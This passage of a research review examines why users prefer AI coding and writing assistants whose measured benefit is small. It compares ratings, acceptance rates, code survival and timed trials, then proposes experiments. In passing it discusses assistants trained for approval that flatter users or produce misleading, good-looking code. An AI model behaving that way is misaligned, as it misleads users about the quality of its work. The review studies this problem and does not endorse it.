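Training for approval can help explain why people prefer one assistant to another that is more accurate or more willing to disagree. It explains less about the programming studies. Stray suggestions and slow replies annoyed users of the larger CodeLlama model, and these have little to do with flattery. Santos and Becker's students rated GPT-4's explanations of error messages below the handwritten ones, even though OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-4. The economists in METR's 2025 trial made their forecasts without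 doing the tasks, so a flattering assistant could not have misled them.

The early Copilot study is the hardest case for this explanation. Codex, the model behind Copilot, was trained to continue existing code, which involves no human ratings. OpenAI or GitHub may also have used ratings or accepted suggestions to adjust the version that participants tried. If they did not, training for approval played no part in the earliest finding.

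Even if the tools were trained to win approval, that training probably did not matter much. A tool that only completes code cannot praise a programmer's plan or take their side in an argument. It could still produce code that looked better than it was, but a model can learn to do that just by imitating well-presented code. Any model that wrote plausible code could also have given participants the starting point they valued.

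## Whether ratings and acceptance counts can stand in for measured benefit

Companies train assistants on ratings, and they also use ratings and acceptance counts to decide which assistant to keep. These figures cost far less to collect than a trial that times people with and without an assistant, and a company that could trust them would not need to run one.

### Usability research before language models

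Researchers who test websites, menus and pointing devices have long asked whether people do best with the design they like best. Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring usability*, compared preference with performance in 57 published studies and found that users preferred the design they performed better with in about three-quarters of the cases. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000), however, found no correlation between accuracy, speed and satisfaction in data from one experiment and a selection of conference papers, and recommended measuring all three.

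Nielsen and Levy had to work from published summaries, so they could record only which design did better on each measure. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, requested the raw data behind 386 papers and received usable data from 73 studies. The tasks in these studies ranged from clicking on targets to writing privacy rules.

In the table, "satisfaction" covers every kind of rating and stated choice, while "preferred design" covers only which design people said they preferred. The third column is the square of the correlation. The last column shows how often the person who scores higher than another on one measure would also score higher on the other measure, if both measures follow bell curves.

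| Measures | Correlation | Variation in common | Same order in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and accuracy | 0.16 | 3% | 55% |
| Satisfaction and speed | 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| Preferred design and few errors | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| Preferred design and speed | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |

Guessing at random would get the order right 50 percent of the time. Using satisfaction to predict how long each person took would make errors only about 2 percent smaller than guessing the average time for everyone.

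Poor questionnaires explain little of the weak correlation between satisfaction and speed. Most researchers had written their own, and these gave less consistent answers than the standard ones. But correcting for their average reliability (0.74, where 1 is perfect) would raise the correlation only from 0.20 to about 0.23.

The averages show a closer link between preference and performance. In the studies that measured both, people were about 20 percent faster with the design they preferred, and their error rate was about 13 percent, compared with 18 percent for the other designs. Nielsen and Levy's result is compatible with such low correlations because they compared averages, in which the quirks of individual users largely cancel out. A company choosing between two designs will usually do better by asking a group of users than by choosing at random, but it can't tell from one user's rating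 how well that user worked.

Nielsen later gave a correlation of 0.44 between performance and preference, according to MeasuringU's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*. Even a correlation of that size would leave about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

Asking people directly about their performance did not clearly work better. In six of the studies that Hornbæk and Law collected, users judged their own accuracy, and their judgments had an average correlation of 0.22 with the measured results. In five studies, users judged how quickly they had worked, and the average correlation was 0.30. Neither average was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with so few studies, the true correlations could be fairly strong or absent.

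These figures may not carry over to AI assistants. A person who clicks the wrong menu item usually finds out at once, but may not notice when an assistant writes a wrong answer that looks right. However, in the RealHumanEval study, two of the three pairs of models had the same order for preference and speed. That is close to Nielsen and Levy's three-quarters, though three pairs are weak evidence.

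### Acceptance rate and feeling productive

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022), in *Productivity Assessment*, looked for a usage statistic that matched how productive Copilot made people feel. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview and matched about 2,000 replies to logs from the same period. They measured how productive each person felt by averaging their agreement with 12 statements about such things as frustration, speed and code quality.

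Acceptance rate predicted this average better than any other statistic the researchers tried. The correlation was 0.24, so it accounted for about 6 percent of the differences between people. Checking whether accepted code was still in the file 30 seconds to ten minutes later predicted people's answers less well, though the researchers had expected it to do better. The longer they waited to check, the worse the predictions generally were.

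A later version, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, explains this by saying that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites it. That is plausible, and participants in the early Copilot study said much the same. But the article also states as a main point that such tools have "a big impact on developer productivity". The survey showed that people who accept more suggestions feel more productive. It did not time anyone's work, so the claim about impact needs other evidence, such as the trial by Peng and colleagues.

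Even if acceptance correlates with feeling productive, and feeling productive correlates with being productive, acceptance may not correlate with being productive. Suppose three developers use the same assistant, and how much time each thinks they save depends partly on how much they really save and partly on how much code the assistant writes for them.

| Developer | Suggestions accepted | Time saved per day, self-estimate | Time saved per day, measured |
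|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 20% | 25 min | 20 min |
| Chloe | 30% | 45 min | 30 min |
| Dan | 40% | 35 min | 10 min |

Dan accepts the most code but loses much of the benefit repairing it. Self-estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with both acceptance and measured savings, but the correlation between acceptance and measured savings is −0.5. A manager who used the highest acceptance rate to decide which assistant, or which developer's habits, to promote would choose the wrong one.

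In general, if a is the correlation between acceptance and self-estimates, and b is the correlation between self-estimates and measured benefit, the correlation between acceptance and measured benefit can lie anywhere in the range

a × b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The third correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if a² and b² add up to more than 1. If a is 0.24 and b is 0.30, a generous value taken from usability research, it could be anywhere from −0.85 to almost 1. A weak positive correlation is more likely than either of these mathematical limits, but the survey data can't establish where in the range the actual correlation falls.

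O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, suggest what the third variable might be. They surveyed 868 scientists who program, most of them at American universities, and scored perceived productivity for the 623 who answered the questions about it. The best predictor was how many lines of generated code people usually accepted at once (correlation 0.31). Scores were also higher among people with less programming experience and among those who used testing, code review and version control less.

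Some people may feel more productive because they check less. But beginners may also gain the most from AI, and scientists writing a quick exploratory script may have little reason to test it. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure actual productivity, so they can't separate these possibilities. Among people who made more use of testing and similar practices, experience made little difference to the score.

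Acceptance also depends on factors unrelated to the assistant. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that a suggestion is more likely to be accepted when the developer has accepted a larger share of past suggestions and when more time has passed since the previous one. Among GitHub's American users, the acceptance rate was 21.2 percent during working hours and 23.5 percent at weekends, although neither the model nor the way Copilot prompted it changed during the study. A company that saw a similar rise after a software update might well attribute it to the update by mistake.

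### Whether accepted code stays in the file

An obvious improvement is to count only the accepted code that people keep. In GitHub's data, this predicted perceived productivity less well than acceptance did, but that is no reason to reject it as a measure of benefit, since people may misjudge their own productivity.

Programmers can accept AI code suggestions and later discard many of them. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), a study of overreliance on AI, programmers kept 13.7 percent of accepted autocomplete suggestions fully intact and discarded 62.2 percent. They discarded 81.1 percent of the passages they had copied from a chat. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analyzed about 53,600 records of what developers did after accepting a suggestion. Developers mostly either kept the code with few changes or removed it completely, and they made most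 of their edits within 15 minutes. They often deleted a suggestion after a first attempt to adapt it.

A count of accepted suggestions therefore includes many that people throw away within the hour. Counting only the suggestions that persist excludes these, but people may also keep text they haven't checked. The same study of overreliance found that writers kept 92.8 percent of the text that AI had inserted into their drafts, more than they kept of their own. The AI may have helped writers far more than programmers, or programmers may have kept less because they had to run their code, while nothing forced writers to check their text. The two groups also differed in their tasks and in the length of the suggestions, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

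The result also depends on when the code is checked. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants eventually changed 74 percent of the generated code they had added to their projects, but it stayed unchanged for about 15 days on average. Most of it would have counted as a success after ten minutes but as a failure at the end of the study. Neither count would be quite right, because programmers also change good code when a project's requirements change.

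A better comparison is with human code in the same project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines that coding agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. When the researchers gave each pull request equal weight, agent code had a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that at any given time, an agent's line that nobody had yet changed was about 17 percent less likely to be modified than a human's. This is evidence against the fear that agents write disposable code, but the result varied with the agent, the date and the method of calculation. The same team examined the effect of measurement choices in a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code: How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict* (2026).

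How long accepted code stays in a project doesn't measure time saved, because code that stays may still have been slow to write. It may also stay because nobody understands it well enough to change it, or because nobody uses it. The measure is still useful for identifying assistants whose suggestions people regret accepting.

### Asking people and measuring them

If self-reports overstate how much AI assistants help, studies that rely on self-reports should reach more positive conclusions. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and recorded the direction of 167 results from studies that explicitly examined productivity. They excluded studies published before 2023 and those whose only participants were students.

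| Kind of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Objective | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

Perceived results were positive more often than objective results, and objective results were about twice as likely to be negative. The difference in positive results was statistically significant, but the researchers call the test exploratory because many results came from the same papers. More than half of the objective results were also positive, so perceptions and measurements usually agreed in direction.

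Part of the difference may come from how the researchers had to classify results. They counted a statistically tested gain as neutral if it was not significant. If a study only described a tendency, they counted it as positive when the authors described it that way, which was the case for 81.5 percent of such results. If perceived results were more often described without a test, they were easier to count as positive. Objective results from small studies would then look neutral even where the benefit was real, as the third explanation predicts.

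Survey wording skews results in the same direction. Wittig and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made things worse. A survey with only this item cannot record a slowdown.

The comparison also uses different results, often from different people, so it doesn't show that any one group misjudged itself. Five of the eight results about the assistants themselves were negative, mostly developers' complaints about wrong answers. People seem able to report both that a tool is unreliable and that it speeds them up.

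### Characters typed and lines accepted

Activity logs avoid the problem of flattering answers, but only if the logged activity is what matters. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey with two years of logs from 800 users of JetBrains programming software. Half of these users used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half never used it. The survey covered 62 professional developers who used AI.

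In the survey, 82.3 percent said AI had made them more productive and 56.5 percent said it had reduced the time they spent coding. About half reported no change in how often they edited their code or switched between tasks. The table shows the average month-to-month change in each count.

| Logged activity | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
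| Text pasted from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 |

Sergeyuk and colleagues use characters typed as a proxy for productivity and report an increase in both the logs and the survey. But more typing is hard to interpret, because an assistant that writes code for people could reduce their typing. People who type more might be building more, writing longer programs or rewriting what the assistant produced. Deletions also increased, which fits the last possibility, though people who write more will also delete more. For every 100 extra characters typed, the AI users made about 17 extra deletions and the non-users about ten.

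The logs don't show that the survey respondents were wrong about their work either, because the logs came from different people. AI users were also more active in general, and some "non-users" may have had ChatGPT open in a browser. Monthly window switches rose by 6.4 each month, which over two years adds up to about seven more per working day. Someone could easily fail to notice such a gradual change, or reasonably decide it wasn't worth mentioning.

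The deeper problem with counting accepted code is that people have to review and maintain whatever is added. Suppose two programmers work on the same fault. One spends an hour finding the cause, deletes 30 lines and adds two. The other accepts a 60-line suggestion that works around the fault without removing its cause. The second programmer scores far higher by characters or lines accepted, but colleagues now have 60 more lines to review and maintain. These counts would also rise if an assistant wrote longer code for the same job.

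### From the developer to the firm

Companies ultimately want working software, and much has to happen between writing code and releasing it. Chen and Stratton used data covering this whole process from Jellyfish, a firm whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data include about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, such as code changes, meetings and completed tasks.

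The researchers compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison works if the firms would have developed similarly without the tools. They argue this is plausible because the time firms need for legal checks, security approval and pilot projects varies for reasons unrelated to their growth.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
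|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | small increase, not significant | small increase, not significant |

A task counted as completed only when the code was in use. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12 percent, far below the 30 percent increase in lines of code. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms had taken on larger tasks once they had AI, since a similar number of tasks could then represent more work. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had grown. Their measure can't show whether the tasks became more valuable.

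They trace the lost gains from agents to slower code reviews, which also drew more comments.

A developer can be right that a coding agent greatly speeds up their work even if the firm gains nothing. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 22. With an agent, the team writes 25. If each review takes as long as before, the firm releases 22 changes, a gain of 10 percent. If changes written with the agent take 10 percent longer to review, the reviewers can handle only 20, the same number the firm released without the agent.

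Every developer on the team can truthfully say that they now write 25 percent more changes, but they would be wrong to conclude that the team delivers 25 percent more. METR's three measures of uplift differ because people take on less valuable tasks, but this gap can appear without that shift, and even when developers judge their own work accurately. A survey that asks developers about "productivity" leaves them to decide whether it means their own coding or the team's results.

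The company's figure doesn't refute the developer's either. More of the extra code could reach users if the company hired another reviewer or found a faster way to check changes. The company would have to measure each stage to learn this, because it would also see satisfied developers and flat releases if the agent did nothing useful.

### Better timing, better answers and better ratings

Ratings and performance sometimes improve together. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while sensors recorded their skin conductance and mouse movements. The system used these signals to guess when someone was struggling, then offered a language model's explanation, which the person could accept or decline.

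Each participant answered 20 questions with each of three versions of the system, in random order. One version offered help when the signals suggested that the person needed it, another adjusted its timing in the wrong direction, and the third adjusted it at random. Higher ratings in the table are better, except for effort.

| Measure | Well timed | Random | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
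| Offers of help accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Own performance, self-rated | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Effort, self-rated | 2.66 | 3.19 | 3.22 |
| Efficiency of the system, rated | 3.91 | 3.67 | 3.52 |
| Dependability of the system, rated | 3.60 | 3.32 | 3.10 |

People answered most accurately with the well-timed version, which also did best on every other measure. Its advantage over both other versions was statistically significant in every case. Those two versions ranked in the same order on every measure, although people's ratings of their own performance and effort were almost identical for both.

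Liu and colleagues emphasise a larger improvement, from 41 to 62 percent correct. But the 41 percent comes from a block that everyone did first, so practice may have contributed. The comparison with random timing is fairer and shows a gain of 7 percentage points. The well-timed version also offered help somewhat more often, about 14 times in 20 questions compared with 11 or 12. That difference was not significant, but some of the benefit may have come from the extra help rather than from its timing.

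Most participants in this study said they accepted or declined help depending on how sure they were of the answer. Accepting an offer therefore showed that it had come when the person wanted it, which was what differed between the versions. The same inference doesn't hold for most code assistants, because a programmer may accept a suggestion just to look at it.

### When a rating is informative

Ratings are most useful when people can observe what they are rating. Users can tell whether help arrives at a bad moment, whether replies are slow and whether an hour's work was tiring, and their reports are the best available measure of effort or enjoyment. Users are much worse at judging whether code has a hidden security hole, what they will remember next week or how long a task would have taken without AI.

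It also helps if the same people have tried the alternatives on similar work, as Liu and colleagues' participants had. The question should be specific and let people report that AI didn't help. Asking "How many minutes did this task take, and how many would it have taken without AI?" gives researchers something to check, unlike asking whether people agree that "AI makes me more productive", which they may do for many reasons. A company should also ask whoever handles any extra work AI creates. Developers can report on writing code, but reviewers know more about whether that code is easy to check.

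Average ratings are more reliable than individual ones, but asking more people won't remove a mistake they all share, such as the one in the experts' forecasts for METR's 2025 trial. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that even if ratings correlate well with measured benefit, they may stop doing so once a company trains an assistant on them.

Acceptance rate is best suited to detecting changes in the quality of one tool's suggestions. If the same developers do the same kind of work, and the tool offers suggestions equally often, a sudden fall after an update probably means that the suggestions got worse. Comparisons between different developers, or between tools that interrupt people at different rates, reflect people's habits as well as the quality of the suggestions.

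A company can test either figure before relying on it. It could randomly assign a few hundred ordinary tasks to two assistants, measure the time and corrections each task needs before release, and check whether the assistant with better ratings also did better on those measures. It would have to repeat the test when it moved from autocomplete to agents, because accepting a whole change is a very different decision from accepting the next line.

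## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation. A developer who keeps using an assistant that saves no measurable time may have misjudged the time, may find the work less tiring, or may have saved too little time for the study to detect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change something that matters under one but not another. The table lists six such changes and what each explanation predicts if no other applies.

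| Change | Users misjudge their performance | Users gain something unmeasured | Studies miss real gains | Training rewards approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users see their own results before choosing | Preference falls if the results show no gain | Preference stays | Preference stays, because the results show a gain on average | Preference falls if it depended on hidden errors, but stays if users enjoy agreement |
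| Users wrongly believe an AI is helping | Self-estimates rise without a gain | No relief, so no preference | No gain, so no preference | No AI answers to like, so no preference |
| Two assistants demand equal effort | Gap shrinks if ease misled users | Gap shrinks if users wanted relief | No change | Users still prefer the more agreeable one |
| The sample is larger | Gap remains | Gap remains | A gain appears | Gap remains |
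| The model is better | Self-estimates follow the gain only loosely | Preference depends on effort more than speed | The gain is easier to detect | Gap remains if developers still train on ratings |
| Developers train on outcomes instead of ratings | Gap remains | Preference depends on effort | No change | Gap shrinks |

Some of these tests can't separate every pair of explanations. For example, if equalizing effort made the gap disappear, users might have mistaken ease for speed or simply liked the ease.

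### When people see the results

The most direct test would show people how they did with and without an assistant, then let them choose. An experiment in physics classes, without AI, comes fairly close. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) taught 149 Harvard students one topic in a lecture and another in an active class, randomly assigning which topic each student learned in which format. Both formats used the same handouts and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students filled in the answers, whereas in the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before they saw the solution.

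After each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They were also less keen to have all their physics courses taught that way. Ratings and test scores ranked the classes in opposite orders without any AI training involved, and the study had enough power to detect the better test scores.

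The researchers tried two ways of explaining to students why a smooth lecture can create a false sense of learning. They interviewed 17 participants, 16 of whom had found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow, and showed them the study's results at the end of the interviews. Fourteen said the results would change how they studied. In another course, which used active learning throughout, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the subject near the start. At the end of the semester, more than 65 percent of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75 percent said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it.

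This suggests that information can change preferences, but the evidence is weak. The course had no comparison group without the talk, and a semester of active classes might have persuaded students anyway. The interviewees only said what they intended to do. Both groups may also have come to trust the method more without getting better at judging how much they had learned.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the original mistake partly to processing fluency. Students who rated the instructor as more effective felt they had learned more, and once the analysis included that rating, the type of class made no further difference to how much they felt they had learned. But "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are nearly the same opinion, so we would expect students who hold one to hold the other.

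The mistake is common but not universal. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* surveyed students in ordinary courses and found that 67.5 percent of those in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. Medical students in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more from the active sessions. The trial's researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. But experience does not reliably prevent the mistake, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial made it after working on their projects for years.

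The closest evidence on AI comes from Contractor and Reyes, whose students estimated the AI's small benefit about correctly and mostly called the AI helpful. But because there was some benefit, the experiment doesn't show what people do when their results show no benefit.

### What METR's staff reported

People who know about other users' mistakes may give more cautious estimates. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR found that its own employees reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup. These employees were presumably more aware than most respondents that developers in the earlier trial had overestimated their time savings.

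METR offers four possible readings:

- Knowing about the trial made its staff more realistic.
- Staff gave the trial too much weight and now underestimate their gains.
- Their work differs from other people's, and AI may help less with it.
- They are less able to switch to the tasks where AI adds most value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't confirm it because nobody measured the staff's actual gains. The result might also reflect who replied, since METR's staff and their contacts answered far more often than the strangers it emailed. If the strangers who replied were mostly enthusiasts, the staff might look cautious only by comparison. Staff may also have felt awkward about reporting a large gain after their employer had published evidence against such reports.

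In a future survey, METR could tell a random half of respondents about the earlier trial before they answer. If that half reported smaller gains, differences in their work or in response rates could not be the reason. METR would still have to measure some people's work to find out whether the smaller estimates were more accurate.

### When no AI is helping

Researchers can study the effect of belief alone by telling people that an AI is helping them when there isn't one, much as a medical trial gives some patients a sugar pill. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked participants to unscramble words and told them that an AI would watch them through a webcam, judge their stress and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. The puzzles actually came in random order.

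In the main experiment, 75 people each did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test with 64 people and a faster task. A letter flashed on the screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants had to say which of two letters it was. They did this 200 times with a supposed AI adjusting the pace and 200 times without it.

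| | With the supposed AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people expected to solve, out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Puzzles they solved | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Letters people estimated they would get or had got right, out of 200 | 142 | 130 |
| Letter answers that were correct | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| Average response time | 604 ms | 611 ms |

People expected to solve about 16 percent more puzzles with an AI that did not exist. Their average forecast for working with it was almost exactly right, but they underestimated how well they would do alone. The developers in METR's study made a different mistake. Before they started, they forecast their unaided times fairly well but expected too much of AI.

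After finishing the puzzles, people rated their performance in both conditions lower than they had expected, but they still thought they had done better with the supposed AI.

Expectations of AI were also hard to lower. Kloft and colleagues told half their participants that the system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, but they still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, those who had to prove they understood the warning before continuing no longer expected more correct answers, but still expected to be faster.

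Belief had little or no effect on actual performance. The 7-millisecond gain in the letter task is about 1 percent, and participants gained 23 milliseconds from practice between the first and second halves of the session. If belief had caused the 7-millisecond gain, one would expect it to be larger among people who later said they had believed in the AI, but it was not. Participants answered that question after learning of the deception, so some may have misreported what they had believed.

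Kosch and colleagues found that people who expected more from the AI, relative to working alone, also did relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). This doesn't show that optimism helped them, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to be more or less optimistic.

These experiments show that people can misjudge how much an assistant helps them even when it doesn't reduce their effort, has no undetected benefit and wasn't trained to win approval. They provide less evidence about preference. In an earlier experiment by Kosch and colleagues with 255 people, two groups were told that a system was adjusting the difficulty. When asked whether they intended to use the assistant, the groups averaged about 3.3 and 2.9 out of 7, which is mild disagreement. So believing that AI improves performance may not be enough to make people want it, at least for word puzzles.

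Neither research team found a significant difference in reported workload when participants believed an AI was helping them, and in the main puzzle experiment the average was slightly higher with the supposed AI. This is some evidence that the relief doctors report from AI scribes does not come only from expecting it, though writing clinical notes is very different from unscrambling words.

### Assistants that make people think first

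If people like assistants because they take little effort to use, they should like an assistant less when it makes them think, even if they do better with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by showing 199 people photographs of meals and asking them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

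Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others got "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an answer. One asked for a decision before showing the suggestion, another showed it only on request, and a third made people wait 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
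| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Would like to use it often, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, although people with no AI did even better. The more often people said they would like to use the system, the worse they tended to do on those questions. The study is therefore well known for showing that people dislike the designs that protect them from an AI's mistakes.

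The averages support that conclusion less strongly. The difference between 3.78 and 3.62 was not statistically significant. Only people who enjoy demanding thought liked the forcing designs significantly less (3.44 versus 3.75), and they also gained the most from them. Across all questions, people got about as many answers right with either kind of design, so those who preferred to see the suggestion at once lost no accuracy overall. They also preferred either kind of AI help to none, and did much better with it.

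The averages imply that when the AI was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate suggestions and 67 percent with forcing. If those rates held for other AIs, forcing would help only when the AI was right less than about four-fifths of the time. This calculation is rough and rests on small differences, but it shows why a design that protected users from a weak model might hinder them with a better one.

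Later studies have used similar designs with language models. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, some with planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

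People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. The difference was significant only in comparison with the group that considered changes, not with the group that had no questions. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that their judgements were less accurate than those of the group with no questions. The group that did both exercises gave the highest ratings for helpfulness, although it had the most to do and was no more accurate than the others. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried three of the versions, only one preferred having no questions. So the most effective design again couldn't be identified from the ratings, but people didn't simply favour the least effort.

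In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people tried chatbots that made them wait, answer questions or write more themselves. They reported a higher workload than with ordinary ChatGPT, and several doubted that the design with the largest increase was worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three designs meant to force people to think failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

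None of these experiments held effort equal. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding total time equal. Its 398 participants wrote a short argument about the four-day working week and then, without AI, looked for errors in eight passages on the same subject. While writing, some had an ordinary chatbot based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and others had a version that coached them but would not write text until their draft contained a position and a supporting argument.

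The second group reported more effort and spent longer writing, but they checked the passages faster, so total time did not differ significantly. Their checks were about as accurate. AI text made up 27 percent of their essays on average, compared with 47 percent with the ordinary chatbot. Once the chatbot could write for them, only 46 of 98 people asked it to. The others may have preferred to write for themselves, but getting text also required switching modes, and many people stick with a default.

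Su and colleagues also tested a version that gave users access after a similar delay, whether or not they had made any progress. People who had to earn access checked the passages faster than this group too, which suggests that their advantage did not come from waiting alone. But the researchers recruited the delayed group separately, and a software fault prevented 14 of its 94 members from ever getting access.

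The comparison by Eleftheriou and colleagues comes closest to holding effort equal, because guided hints improved puzzle scores without detectably increasing workload. If users wanted only the best result for a given effort, they should have rated the hints higher than the standard assistant, but the ratings were not detectably higher. However, the study was small, and participants had no other assistant to compare theirs with.

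### Larger samples, better models and different training

Pooling small programming studies revealed a gain that many of them would have missed on their own, as the third explanation predicts. But that explanation can't account for METR's 2025 trial.

Better models probably help more, and self-estimates have risen too. In METR's survey, respondents' median estimate of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is a retrospective estimate for the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because they concern different people and value is not the same as speed. Self-estimates and measured speed-ups have probably moved in the same direction, but this doesn't show that people have become better at judging the size of the benefit.

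Outcome-based training has been tested the least. Rewarding fully correct code made Wen and colleagues' models less misleading, but the evaluators did not choose which model to work with. Naveed and Fain's less popular objective assistant differed from the default in its instructions, not its training. Users might still come to prefer an assistant trained on outcomes once they had seen what it did for them.

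### An experiment with a paid choice

A single experiment could test several of these predictions. Suppose 300 programmers each do 12 short tasks, and a coin flip decides for each task whether they may use an assistant. After every task, they fill in a workload questionnaire. At the end, they estimate how much the assistant changed their speed and accuracy.

A random half of the participants then see their own results with and without the assistant, including errors that an expert found in their code. Twelve tasks are too few to measure one person's gain precisely, so they also see the average gain from an earlier group. With 150 people in each half, the researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation between the halves in what people do next.

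Each participant then names the smallest payment they would accept to do a final task without the assistant. The researchers draw an amount at random. If it is at least as high as the participant's price, the participant receives the drawn amount and works without the assistant. Otherwise, they use the assistant and get no extra payment. Participants do best by naming their true price, because it determines only whether they accept the offer, not how much they receive.

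The final task also pays a bonus of $1 for every minute saved if the code is correct. Suppose the assistant saves two minutes, but people believe it saves ten. Without feedback, they ask for $13 on average to give it up, and with feedback they ask for $5. The $8 difference is the value they placed on the eight minutes they wrongly expected to save. Of the remaining $5, $2 is for the time the assistant does save and $3 is for something else, possibly relief from effort.

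| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| No gain in speed or correctness, and feedback lowers the price to almost nothing | Users misjudge their performance |
| No gain, a lower workload with the assistant, and a price that feedback hardly changes | Users gain something unmeasured |
| A clear gain, and a price that matches its value with or without feedback | Earlier studies missed a real gain |

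To test training for approval, the researchers would need two versions of the assistant built on the same model, one trained on ratings and the other on outcomes. They would assign each person to one version. If people demanded more to give up the version trained on ratings, even though it helped them less, that would favour the fourth explanation. If feedback on their results removed this difference, training for approval would have worked by making users misjudge those results, and both explanations would be right.

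Other results would fit two explanations. If the price stayed high after feedback but workload was no lower, people might value some other benefit, such as learning something new, or they might like being agreed with. If the price stayed high and the confidence interval for time saved included both zero and a useful gain, users could be paying for relief or for a real saving the experiment failed to detect. A partial fall in price, as in the invented figures, would suggest that people had misjudged the time and also gained something else.

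Recruitment could still spoil the experiment, as it did METR's follow-up, because the programmers who would ask the highest price are also the most likely to refuse six tasks without AI. The researchers would have to pay enough to keep them in the study, and record who declined and why.
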